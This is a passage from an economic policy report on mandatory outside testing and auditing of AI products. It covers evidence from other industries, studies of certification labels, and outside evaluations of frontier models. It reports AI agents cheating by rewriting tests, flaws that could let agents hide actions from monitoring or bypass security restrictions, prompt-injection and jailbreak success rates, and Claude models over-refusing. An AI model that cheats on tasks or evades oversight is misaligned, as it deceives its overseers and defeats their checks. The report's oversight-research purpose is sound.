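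Delay would probably also do more harm in AI. The average quality of new stents barely improved between 2004 and 2013, so patients lost little by waiting. When Grennan and Town repeated their calculation for a market with no existing stents, where each new one would be a much bigger advance, the best length for the extra trials fell from 16 or 17 months to 7 or 8. The rapid improvement in AI models also suggests that shorter trials would be better, and a model could easily be replaced before a two-year trial of it ended.

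The small number of frontier developers makes it harder to apply the evidence from restaurants and toys, industries with thousands of firms. The American stent market, with an average of four makers, is more similar. Having few developers also makes a future AI testing law harder to study. If the law covered all of them, researchers would have no similar untested developers for comparison, and any change in safety might reflect the release of new models rather than the law.

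The biggest difference may be that AI has no settled test. There is no agreed way to measure, for example, whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely teenager. In the other industries, a laboratory can measure whether a toy contains more than 100 parts per million of lead, a restaurant inspector deducts 3 points for evidence of cockroaches and 5 for food at the wrong temperature, and a stent trial counts how many patients need another procedure.

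When Grennan and Town assumed in their model that each month of a trial was only one-fifth as informative, extra testing before sale produced almost no benefit, and the best policy was to require little or none. The same was true when they halved the uncertainty about new stents. A mandate that works well for stents could therefore waste money on a product whose tests reveal little, or whose quality buyers can already judge.

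AI companies might be better placed than hospitals to learn about a product after its release. Grennan and Town estimate that if doctors could have learned as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, total surplus would have been 15% to 18% higher and Europe would have needed no further trials before sale. Hospitals did not collect the data this would have required. A company that runs its own chatbot can record conversations and quickly withdraw a faulty version, although outsiders would need access to those records to check its conclusions. Learning from use is much less suitable for rare disasters, because the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself.

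## Experiments on testers, test accuracy and buyers

Some county inspectors who graded restaurants in Los Angeles seem to have been lenient. A private tester has a stronger reason to be lenient if the firm it tests chooses and pays it. Honest testers can also make mistakes, and buyers may ignore even honest, accurate results. Experiments have examined each problem, though the best evidence on honesty comes from factories rather than AI.

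### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The plants choose and pay the auditors. An audit firm may not check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

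Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator. It covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half stayed under the old system, and the rest faced four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
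- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect to be checked. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. They put 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant meeting the limit.

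The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the change seems to come from better incentives rather than better auditors.

Average pollution at the plants with the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for much of it. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to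 0.11 standard deviations.

The main beneficiaries were bystanders who live near the plants. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 a plant and the costs at $1,300. They did not measure the effect on plants' profits, but honest audits should help a plant that has already paid to treat its waste, because its competitors can no longer save money by buying a false pass instead.

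### What an AI law could copy

A levy on AI developers could fund a central pool, and a regulator could set fees high enough to pay for real testing. The regulator could also hire other experts to repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating tests might be easier than in Gujarat, because a plant's waste water changes from day to day, whereas a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the tester examined. The second tester would still have to ask each question many times, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

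Copying only one of the changes could fail. Duflo and colleagues introduced them together and cannot say how much each contributed, but they argue that the changes support each other. Without re-checks, for instance, an auditor could take a higher fee and file the same false report. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect, although the researchers did not randomise them separately. The reform also depended on a regulator that punished the worst polluters. If nobody acted on truthful reports about a chatbot, its developer would have less reason to fix it.

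Other parts of the reform worked because Gujarat had many plants and many auditors. There were 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, so the regulator could have replaced a dishonest one. Suppose instead there were five frontier developers and three testers able to examine their models. Assigning testers at random would still prevent a developer from picking the most lenient one, but the same pairs would meet repeatedly, which would make collusion easier. Dismissing one tester would remove a third of the testing capacity. A regulator would also struggle to judge accuracy from two or three re-checks a year, because it might not be able to tell a careless tester from an unlucky one.

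An auditor in Gujarat could inspect a plant in about a day. A tester may need much longer to understand a frontier developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must first learn about its client. They also note that testers in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but cite recent American experience as evidence that this does not guarantee honest reports without oversight. The market for downstream products, such as school chatbots, could have enough firms to resemble Gujarat's more closely.

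### Why sellers may prefer an inaccurate test

As in the example of Ash and Birch, two sellers may compete away their profits if buyers know that their products are equally good. An inaccurate test can prevent this by mistakenly failing one of them. Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, call this the differentiation effect. But errors also reduce the extra amount buyers will pay for a certified product, because buyers learn less from each result.

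In an example based on their model, a good chatbot is worth $300 to each buyer and a bad one $100. Two-thirds of chatbots are good, and only the sellers of good ones apply for a certificate. An accurate tester passes every good chatbot, while an inaccurate one fails 10% of them. A seller makes money only when its chatbot has a certificate and its rival's does not. It can then charge the difference between what buyers would pay for each.

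| | Accurate test | Inaccurate test, buyers care about average quality | Inaccurate test, buyers hate disappointment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance that only this seller has a certificate | 22% | 24% | 24% |
| Price it can then charge | $200 | $167 | $194 |
| Expected profit per buyer, before the test fee | $44 | $40 | $47 |

With the inaccurate test, a chatbot without a certificate has a one-in-six chance of being good, so it is worth $133 on average. Buyers who care only about average quality will pay $167 more for a certified one. Other buyers are loss-averse, meaning that a shortfall from what they expected bothers them more than an equal gain pleases them. In the example, they will pay only $106 for the uncertified chatbot, because it would probably disappoint them. This lower price makes a certificate more valuable and leaves sellers better off than with an accurate test. Shapiro and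 Vu prove that errors in the test always reduce sellers' profits when buyers care only about average quality, but can raise them when buyers are loss-averse.

They then ran an experiment with 152 students in Vietnam, who traded in groups of two sellers and two buyers for small amounts of real money. Sellers could pay for a certificate showing a product's quality score. Accurate certificates always showed the true score, while inaccurate ones showed it with a probability of 50% to 90% and otherwise showed a random score. Quality ranged from 50 to 100 in some sessions and only from 80 to 100 in others, where competing products were therefore more alike.

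| Quality range | Certificate | Average price | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80–100 | None | 55.7 | 49.2 | 39.3 |
| 80–100 | Accurate | 60.3 | 45.8 | 36.2 |
| 80–100 | Inaccurate | 78.7 | 64.1 | 15.3 |
| 50–100 | None | 70.9 | 48.8 | 9.5 |
| 50–100 | Accurate | 63.6 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
| 50–100 | Inaccurate | 75.3 | 44.8 | 4.5 |

When products were similar in quality, sellers earned 40% more with inaccurate certificates than with accurate ones, and buyers earned 58% less. Sellers bought fewer certificates when they were inaccurate, but they earned more even before certificate fees were subtracted. When quality varied more, the sellers' gain was small enough to be due to chance.

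Accurate certificates helped buyers only when quality varied widely. When products were similar in quality, buyers and sellers both earned less than they did without certificates. Sellers would have gained if they had not paid fees, which averaged 9 points per seller.

The evidence for the large difference for similar products is thin. All the results for inaccurate certificates came from one session of 20 students, and all those for accurate certificates came from one session of 12. A single group that happened to settle on high prices could account for much of the gap. Only 27% of sellers bought an inaccurate certificate, so in about half of the pairs neither seller would have had one, and a mistaken result could not have distinguished them. Shapiro and Vu suggest that buyers' differing beliefs about quality also weakened competition.

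If their theory is right, developers with nearly identical chatbots could gain more from a badge that some of them win by luck than from a certificate that all of them earn. A developer with a clearly better chatbot would want an accurate test. Developers that sell to large companies might also want one, if those customers buy enough to care mainly about average quality. An industry's support for a particular test is therefore weak evidence that the test is accurate.

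### Choosing which products to test

Even a perfectly accurate tester may not have time to test everything. In *How to Make Better and/or Cheaper Products Accessible to Buyers*, Song and Vollstaedt (2022) studied this problem with 96 people at the University of Michigan. Each market had six sellers, who chose their product's quality and price, and six buyers, who could see only the prices. A computer played the tester and could reveal the quality of at most two products.

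In half of the sessions, the computer picked two products at random to test. In the other half, sellers could apply for a test by stating their product's quality. The computer ruled out any product if another applicant's product was better on price or quality and no worse on the other, then tested the best of the remaining products. A seller caught lying paid a fine larger than its revenue.

Buyers' average surplus was 5.8 points with random testing and 8.7 when sellers could apply for testing. The maximum was 9.5, which assumes every buyer bought the ideal product at cost, so letting sellers apply raised the surplus from 61% of the maximum to 91%. Sellers offered better value, and the tester spent its limited time on products worth buying. In the underlying theory, competition for tests pushes prices down to cost, so sellers do not share in the gain.

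This method is less suitable for finding dangerous products, because the worst sellers have no reason to apply. That does little harm when buyers understand what a missing result means. But a harmful chatbot would go untested, and people who ignored test results could keep using it. Random selection was wasteful here, but it helped in Gujarat by keeping auditors from knowing which readings the colleges would check. A regulator could use applications to choose products for a buyers' guide, while still re-checking testers at random and testing risky products whose makers don't apply.

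### Whether people respond to AI labels

When both sellers in Shapiro and Vu's experiment published accurate scores, buyers chose the better deal 87% of the time when the range of quality was wide and 98% when it was narrow. They could subtract the price from the score to see what they would earn. It is much harder to use a label on an AI product to decide what to buy.

Survey findings conflict on whether such labels raise trust. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that labels significantly increased their stated trust and willingness to use AI, whether the stakes were low or high. But Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the body that issued them. Participants wanted AI systems to have a verification seal more than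 any other kind, but understood that kind least.

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, gives one possible explanation for the conflict. It describes a "trust tipping point" theory, which holds that labels help most with products people already trust moderately and help little with products they trust very little or a great deal. If this is true of AI, a label would help a fairly well-regarded small developer more than a famous one that users already trust a great deal.

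Asking people to make a decision is a better test than asking how they feel. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it a financial adviser should invest. Those given an AI adviser with no certificate invested €51,673 on average. The average was €54,454 when the same adviser had a certificate from TÜV, a German testing body known for car inspections, and €56,020 when people learned that a mathematical proof had confirmed that the AI worked correctly. These differences were not statistically significant, and neither the certificate nor the proof raised stated trust.

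The experiment could have missed a modest effect. With about 130 people in each group and widely varying answers, the certificate's true effect on the amount invested could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about €5,000 to a rise of about €10,000. Participants were also investing imaginary money. And they read a warning that the certificate covered standards and processes and did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, so anyone who took the warning seriously had little reason to invest more.

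News of the adviser's results had a much larger effect. Tausch and colleagues told half of the participants that their investment had gained 10% a year and the rest that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain, even though participants read that market conditions had contributed to the result. People may similarly trust a chatbot because it has not failed them yet, but that is poor evidence about rare, serious faults.

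In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them, and some saw a warning about this tendency. The warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and slightly reduced people's stated willingness to return, but had limited effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed them. A certificate might work differently from a warning, but this result is a reason not to assume that a change in stated trust means a change in behaviour.

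None of these AI experiments had participants choose between products with their own money, so they do not show how many sales a certified developer would take from a rival. The Los Angeles restaurant cards are better evidence that a public grade can change what people buy. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers, such as those choosing an AI adviser for a bank, might make better use of a mathematical proof than the public because they would understand it.

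### Trust that a test does not justify

A label can also persuade people of something that nobody has tested. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI before judging AI systems in cars. The word "trustworthy" led people to see the technology as more benevolent and easier to use, but it did not significantly change their judgements of specific situations.

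Even a label backed by a real check can mislead. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study of a seal for shopping websites. The seal certified a company's business and security practices, but shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good. In their own experiment, people who heard about the mathematical proof felt they understood the AI adviser better than those who heard nothing, though the study materials barely explained what such a proof was.

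Some people distrust seals instead. *Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment with 757 people, links scepticism about web seals to greater mistrust of the provider and a weaker feeling of protection. A careful developer could therefore pay for a certificate and lose some customers' trust by displaying it.

AI audits could easily cause the same confusion as the shopping seal. A parent who sees that a chatbot has passed a child-safety audit may assume the auditor checked how it talks to children, but SB 1119 does not require this check.

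## What outside tests of AI products have shown so far

Almost every outside check of an AI product so far has either been voluntary for the developer or taken place without its help. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups evaluate early versions of its models. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, offensive hacking and planning laboratory work, among other things. Checks like these can show what outsiders can find and whether developers act on it. They are weaker evidence about the effects of a mandate, because the developer usually chooses the testers, what they examine and how much they may publish.

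### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic argues in published reports that its models pose a low risk of catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its reviews are closer to audits than to tests, because METR mostly judges Anthropic's own evidence.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such damage rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. That conclusion may not hold for more capable models. The reviewers also found the evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and they were not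 confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's reviewers had access only to the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

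This review would be of little help to a hospital choosing between Claude and a competitor's model, because it covers only one company and gives no grade. A competitor could use it to learn what kinds of evidence METR finds unconvincing and improve its own risk report.

The clearest effect of METR's reviews has been on Anthropic's documents. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research. The report relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, some of it from METR's own tests, and expected Anthropic to revise the report. Better surveys might lead to better decisions about later models, but they don't by themselves make a chatbot safer.

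METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the same subject in November, with much deeper access. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A second opinion is valuable here because a company has an obvious interest in deciding that it has not reached its own threshold.

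The public cannot check much of the evidence, however. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic redacted the most important data, which it said could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Redaction protects the tested firm's trade secrets, but it also denies rivals the information they would most want from an outside check.

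In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. It is also hard to tell whether a model that does well on published alignment tests is well behaved or has merely learned to pass them. If Cotra is right, an audit mandate passed now could make developers pay for checks against a standard that doesn't exist yet. A mandate might also help create a standard sooner if it required companies to state their safety claims in a common form.

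### Who controls what evaluators publish

Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to the Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their terms have since become more generous but still differ considerably between evaluators.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
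| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can challenge this publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |
| OpenAI pilot, July–August 2026 (METR and Redwood Research) | Internal code, documents and some staff | Broad summary only; OpenAI could redact without evaluators disclosing it |
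| OpenAI, announced November 2026 (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) | An agreed scope for each | Evaluators publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious people. Anthropic wants evaluators to examine this material and publish their reasoned conclusions instead. The six METR staff embedded at Anthropic have company laptops and office space, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. The METR staff can't access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

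The right to request a delay could matter almost as much as the right to redact, because a developer may replace a model before the report on it appears. The companies can also end these terms whenever they want. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the reform there.

OpenAI's pilot gives the best evidence that embedded evaluators can improve a product. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes two of the flaws that METR and Redwood found. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The other might have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get around security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, though the evaluators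 had not verified this.

If the patches work, Codex users benefit without reading or understanding the findings. Other developers gain less. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, which may not be enough for a competitor to check its own agents for the same faults. Keeping the details secret makes sense until the developer has fixed a flaw. After that, secrecy may mainly leave each developer to discover the same problem separately.

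### Gray Swan's comparison of models

Outside testers don't need a developer's permission to test a public product, so they can cover companies that would rather not take part. On December 1, 2026, the AI safety and security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks (Gray Swan, 2026). One measures how often AI agents cheat by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. For instance, an agent asked to repair a program might rewrite the test meant to show whether the repair worked.

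Across Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice to aim for a rate very close to zero, since agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If a downstream firm's agent got 20 a day, it would cheat about once a week at the 0.8% rate and about 13 times a day at the 62.8% rate. The firm's tasks will differ from Gray Swan's, but a gap this large should influence which model it picks.

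A well-known brand is a poor substitute for testing, because models from the same company can behave very differently. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, far less often than its Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low cheating rate also doesn't mean that a model is safe in other ways. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results for prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the AI reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A single overall grade would hide whether a model is prone to cheating or vulnerable to attack.

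The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a second test of cheating, CheatBench, in the autumn of 2026, with rather different results. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates of 78% for Grok and 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Both tests rank Opus 5.5 well and Grok badly, but OpenAI's models, which took the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking, took neither of the top two in CheatBench. The tests used different tasks and may have covered different versions of the models, so both results could be right. If lawmakers had made one of these tests official, their choice would still have affected which companies the law favoured.

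Cheating by AI models is also hard to count. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used an AI monitor to read models' reasoning and actions, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Customers can sometimes reduce cheating themselves. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can help.

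Gray Swan funds its public tests itself and keeps control of the findings, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. Those models did badly, so there is no sign that Gray Swan favoured them, but helping to design a test could still make it easier for Nvidia to prepare later models for it.

Gray Swan publishes its results for anyone to reuse, so rivals can see how they compare. Zico Kolter, its co-founder, hopes this will start a "race to the top". The tracker is too new for anyone to know whether it will. OpenAI and Anthropic had lowered their cheating rates before the tracker existed, so it did not cause their low scores.

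### Competitors as testers

A competitor has the expertise to test a frontier model and may have a strong commercial reason to find faults in it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and neither used the exercise to attack the other. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4, but had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more likely to help with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. This comparison could help customers choose a model that suits their work, since a law firm may prefer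 a refusal to an invented case, while a novelist may not.

The companies also learned from each other's methods. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, said that no single team could explore all the useful ways of designing such tests. It is less clear whether the exercise improved any product. OpenAI said that GPT-5 did better on several of the weaknesses, but it had released GPT-5 before the results came out and may have been working on those weaknesses anyway.

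In this cooperative exchange, neither side could get the other's product withdrawn. Plambeck and Taylor's *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (2019) models a more hostile kind of testing, in which firms test competitors' products for violations of a standard, hoping to get them blocked from sale. In the model, firms test each other's products less when a regulator also tests, and compliance can fall as a result.

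In a simplified example, suppose a developer can save $600,000 by ignoring a safety rule, but loses $1 million if anyone finds out and the regulator blocks its chatbot. The developer is certain to comply only if the chance of discovery is above 60%. A rival can test the chatbot for $200,000, and the test always detects a violation if there is one. If the regulator then blocks the chatbot, the rival gains $1 million in sales.

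Neither firm can be predictable, because if the developer always complied, the rival would stop testing, and the developer would then have no reason to comply. In the stable outcome, the developer breaks the rule just often enough to make testing barely worthwhile for the rival, which tests just often enough to make breaking the rule barely unprofitable.

| Chance that the regulator tests | Chance that the rival tests | Chance that the developer breaks the rule | Chance that an unsafe chatbot stays on sale |
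|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 60% | 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If no regulator is testing, a test is worthwhile for a rival when the chance of a violation is above 20%. If the regulator has a 50% chance of catching the developer anyway, half of the rival's tests add nothing, so the threshold rises to 40%. The developer can then break the rule twice as often before the rival steps in. If the regulator tests 70% of the time, discovery is likely enough to make the developer comply without the rival's help. The harm comes from weak intervention, as it does with the weak safety floors in Laufer and colleagues' model.

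This counts against a light testing mandate only where rivals would otherwise test seriously. For rivals to do so, the rule has to be clear enough for them to prove a violation, and the regulator has to act on the proof. Writing a rule that clear is difficult while AI has no settled safety tests. Rivals also need lawful access to the product, which a developer's terms of use can restrict. In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

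Each rival has less reason to pay for a test when more rivals share the gain. If the $1 million in lost sales went equally to four rivals, each would gain $250,000 and would pay for a $200,000 test only if it thought the chance of a violation was at least 80%. Each would also prefer that another rival pay. This problem is smaller when there are few frontier developers, but retaliation is then a bigger problem, because two companies that meet in every market can easily retaliate against each other. A developer that exposes a competitor's faults can expect the competitor to look for faults in the developer's own products.

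Rivals may also keep quiet for fear that damage to a competitor's reputation will spread to their own, as it did after RC2's train recall. Customers also have good reason to discount what a company says about its competitor. The 2025 results were believable partly because each company reported some findings that favoured the other.

### American government tests of DeepSeek

Governments can also favour one side. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

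CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models, and that one American model cost 35% less for similar performance. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted.

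A company planning to run DeepSeek's model as an agent could use the security findings to add its own safeguards or choose another model. DeepSeek could use them to train a better model. But American developers gained a free official comparison that favoured their products on safety, politics and price.

Critics objected to the framing more than to the measurements. Eric Hartford, a developer of open-weight models, argued that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses in openly published software as a national security threat, without evidence of spyware or back doors. CAISI was also not neutral, since the Trump administration had asked it both to look for security problems in foreign AI and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation.

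These caveats don't make CAISI's numbers wrong. One of the American models in the comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was open-weight, so openness alone may not explain the gap. But Gray Swan's later prompt-injection test gives reason to doubt that nationality explains it, because the model that attackers compromised most often was made by Nvidia, an American company. A buyer who avoided Chinese models because of CAISI's report could still have chosen one that was just as easy to hijack.

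A mandate that applied the same published test to domestic and foreign models would make favouritism easier to detect, particularly if testers in other countries could repeat the test. Open-weight models are well suited to repeat testing because anyone can download the same copy.

### Time and money

Developers and evaluators rarely publish what an outside evaluation costs. The figures that exist describe very different kinds of work.

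| Evaluation | Duration | People | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | 11 weeks | 4 researchers | None |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 2026 | 3 weeks | 2 researchers | None |
| UK AISI and Gray Swan challenge, 2025 | About a month | A large online community | $171,800 in prizes |

Gray Swan (2025) describes a challenge in which members of the public made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI models to misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times. The prizes came to about $7,800 per model. The full cost was higher, because that figure excludes Gray Swan's staff, the computing and the unpaid time of participants who won nothing.

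Assuming a researcher costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the two embedded evaluations cost roughly $250,000 for 44 weeks of work at Anthropic and $35,000 for 6 weeks at OpenAI. These sums leave out the time of the developers' own employees, who had to answer questions, arrange access and check drafts for trade secrets. A frontier developer could easily afford several times as much, but $250,000 could be more than a small company earns from its homework chatbot.

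Running an evaluation organization costs far more than a single evaluation. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. That money also funds research, incident investigations and many other projects, so it isn't the cost of testing any one model.

### The firms that volunteer

Developers that volunteer for outside testing may differ from those that would accept it only under a mandate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Those four, Nvidia and xAI later signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation. Gray Swan tested models whether or not their makers had signed any such agreement, which allows a crude comparison.

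| Developer | Joined METR's pilot | Signed the White House agreement | Cheating rate in Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google | Yes | Yes | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | No | Yes | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | 10% or more |
| Moonshot, Z.ai | No | No | 10% or more |

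Most of this fits the suspicion that companies that volunteer for testing have better products. If so, evaluators may find more or worse faults elsewhere than they have found at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google is an exception, since it volunteered and still had the model with the worst score. The comparison also covers only one kind of misbehaviour at seven companies, and some of those missing from METR's pilot may not have been invited.

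Firms that volunteer for outside testing may gain the most from a mandate on their competitors. In a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complains that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser restrictions on biology questions. A rule that bound every firm would remove that advantage. Amodei has an interest in making this complaint, and he also concedes that Anthropic's filters block legitimate biologists. A mandate that pushed every developer towards the same filters could leave those biologists without an alternative.

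Embedded evaluators have worked almost entirely at the largest developers, so there is little evidence of what they would find at the many downstream firms a broad mandate could cover. A company with five employees may have no internal risk report to review. Its faults might also be simpler and cheaper to find, as KORA's conversations with children's apps suggest.

Making testing mandatory could also change how much evaluators find. A law can require a developer to hand over documents, but it can't easily make engineers volunteer that the monitoring broke last month. Suppose a cooperative developer has 10 serious faults and evaluators find 60% of them, while a reluctant one has 30 and they find 20%. Evaluators would report six faults at each company but miss four at the first and 24 at the second.

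## Laws, bills and lobbying over AI testing

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Later that month, the Massachusetts Senate and a bipartisan group in Congress proposed stricter checks. Companies have taken sides on these rules, which gives some evidence of who expects to gain from mandatory testing, but interpreting that evidence requires knowing what each rule would make the companies do.

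### What Illinois requires

The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed in May applies mainly to large frontier developers. These are firms that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

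The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might give expert help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. The law therefore does not cover a chatbot that responds badly to a despairing twelve-year-old.

From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor assesses the firm's internal controls and reports whether the firm has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to test a model. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls these reviews "compliance audits", which is more accurate than Morrison Foerster's description of the law as requiring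 safety audits of frontier AI models.

A developer whose framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons could pass the audit by running a test too easy to reveal any danger. The audit could also encourage vague frameworks, because a developer that promises less gives the auditor less to find fault with. Publishing frameworks limits this problem somewhat, because critics can compare them and a developer must publicly justify any major change to its own.

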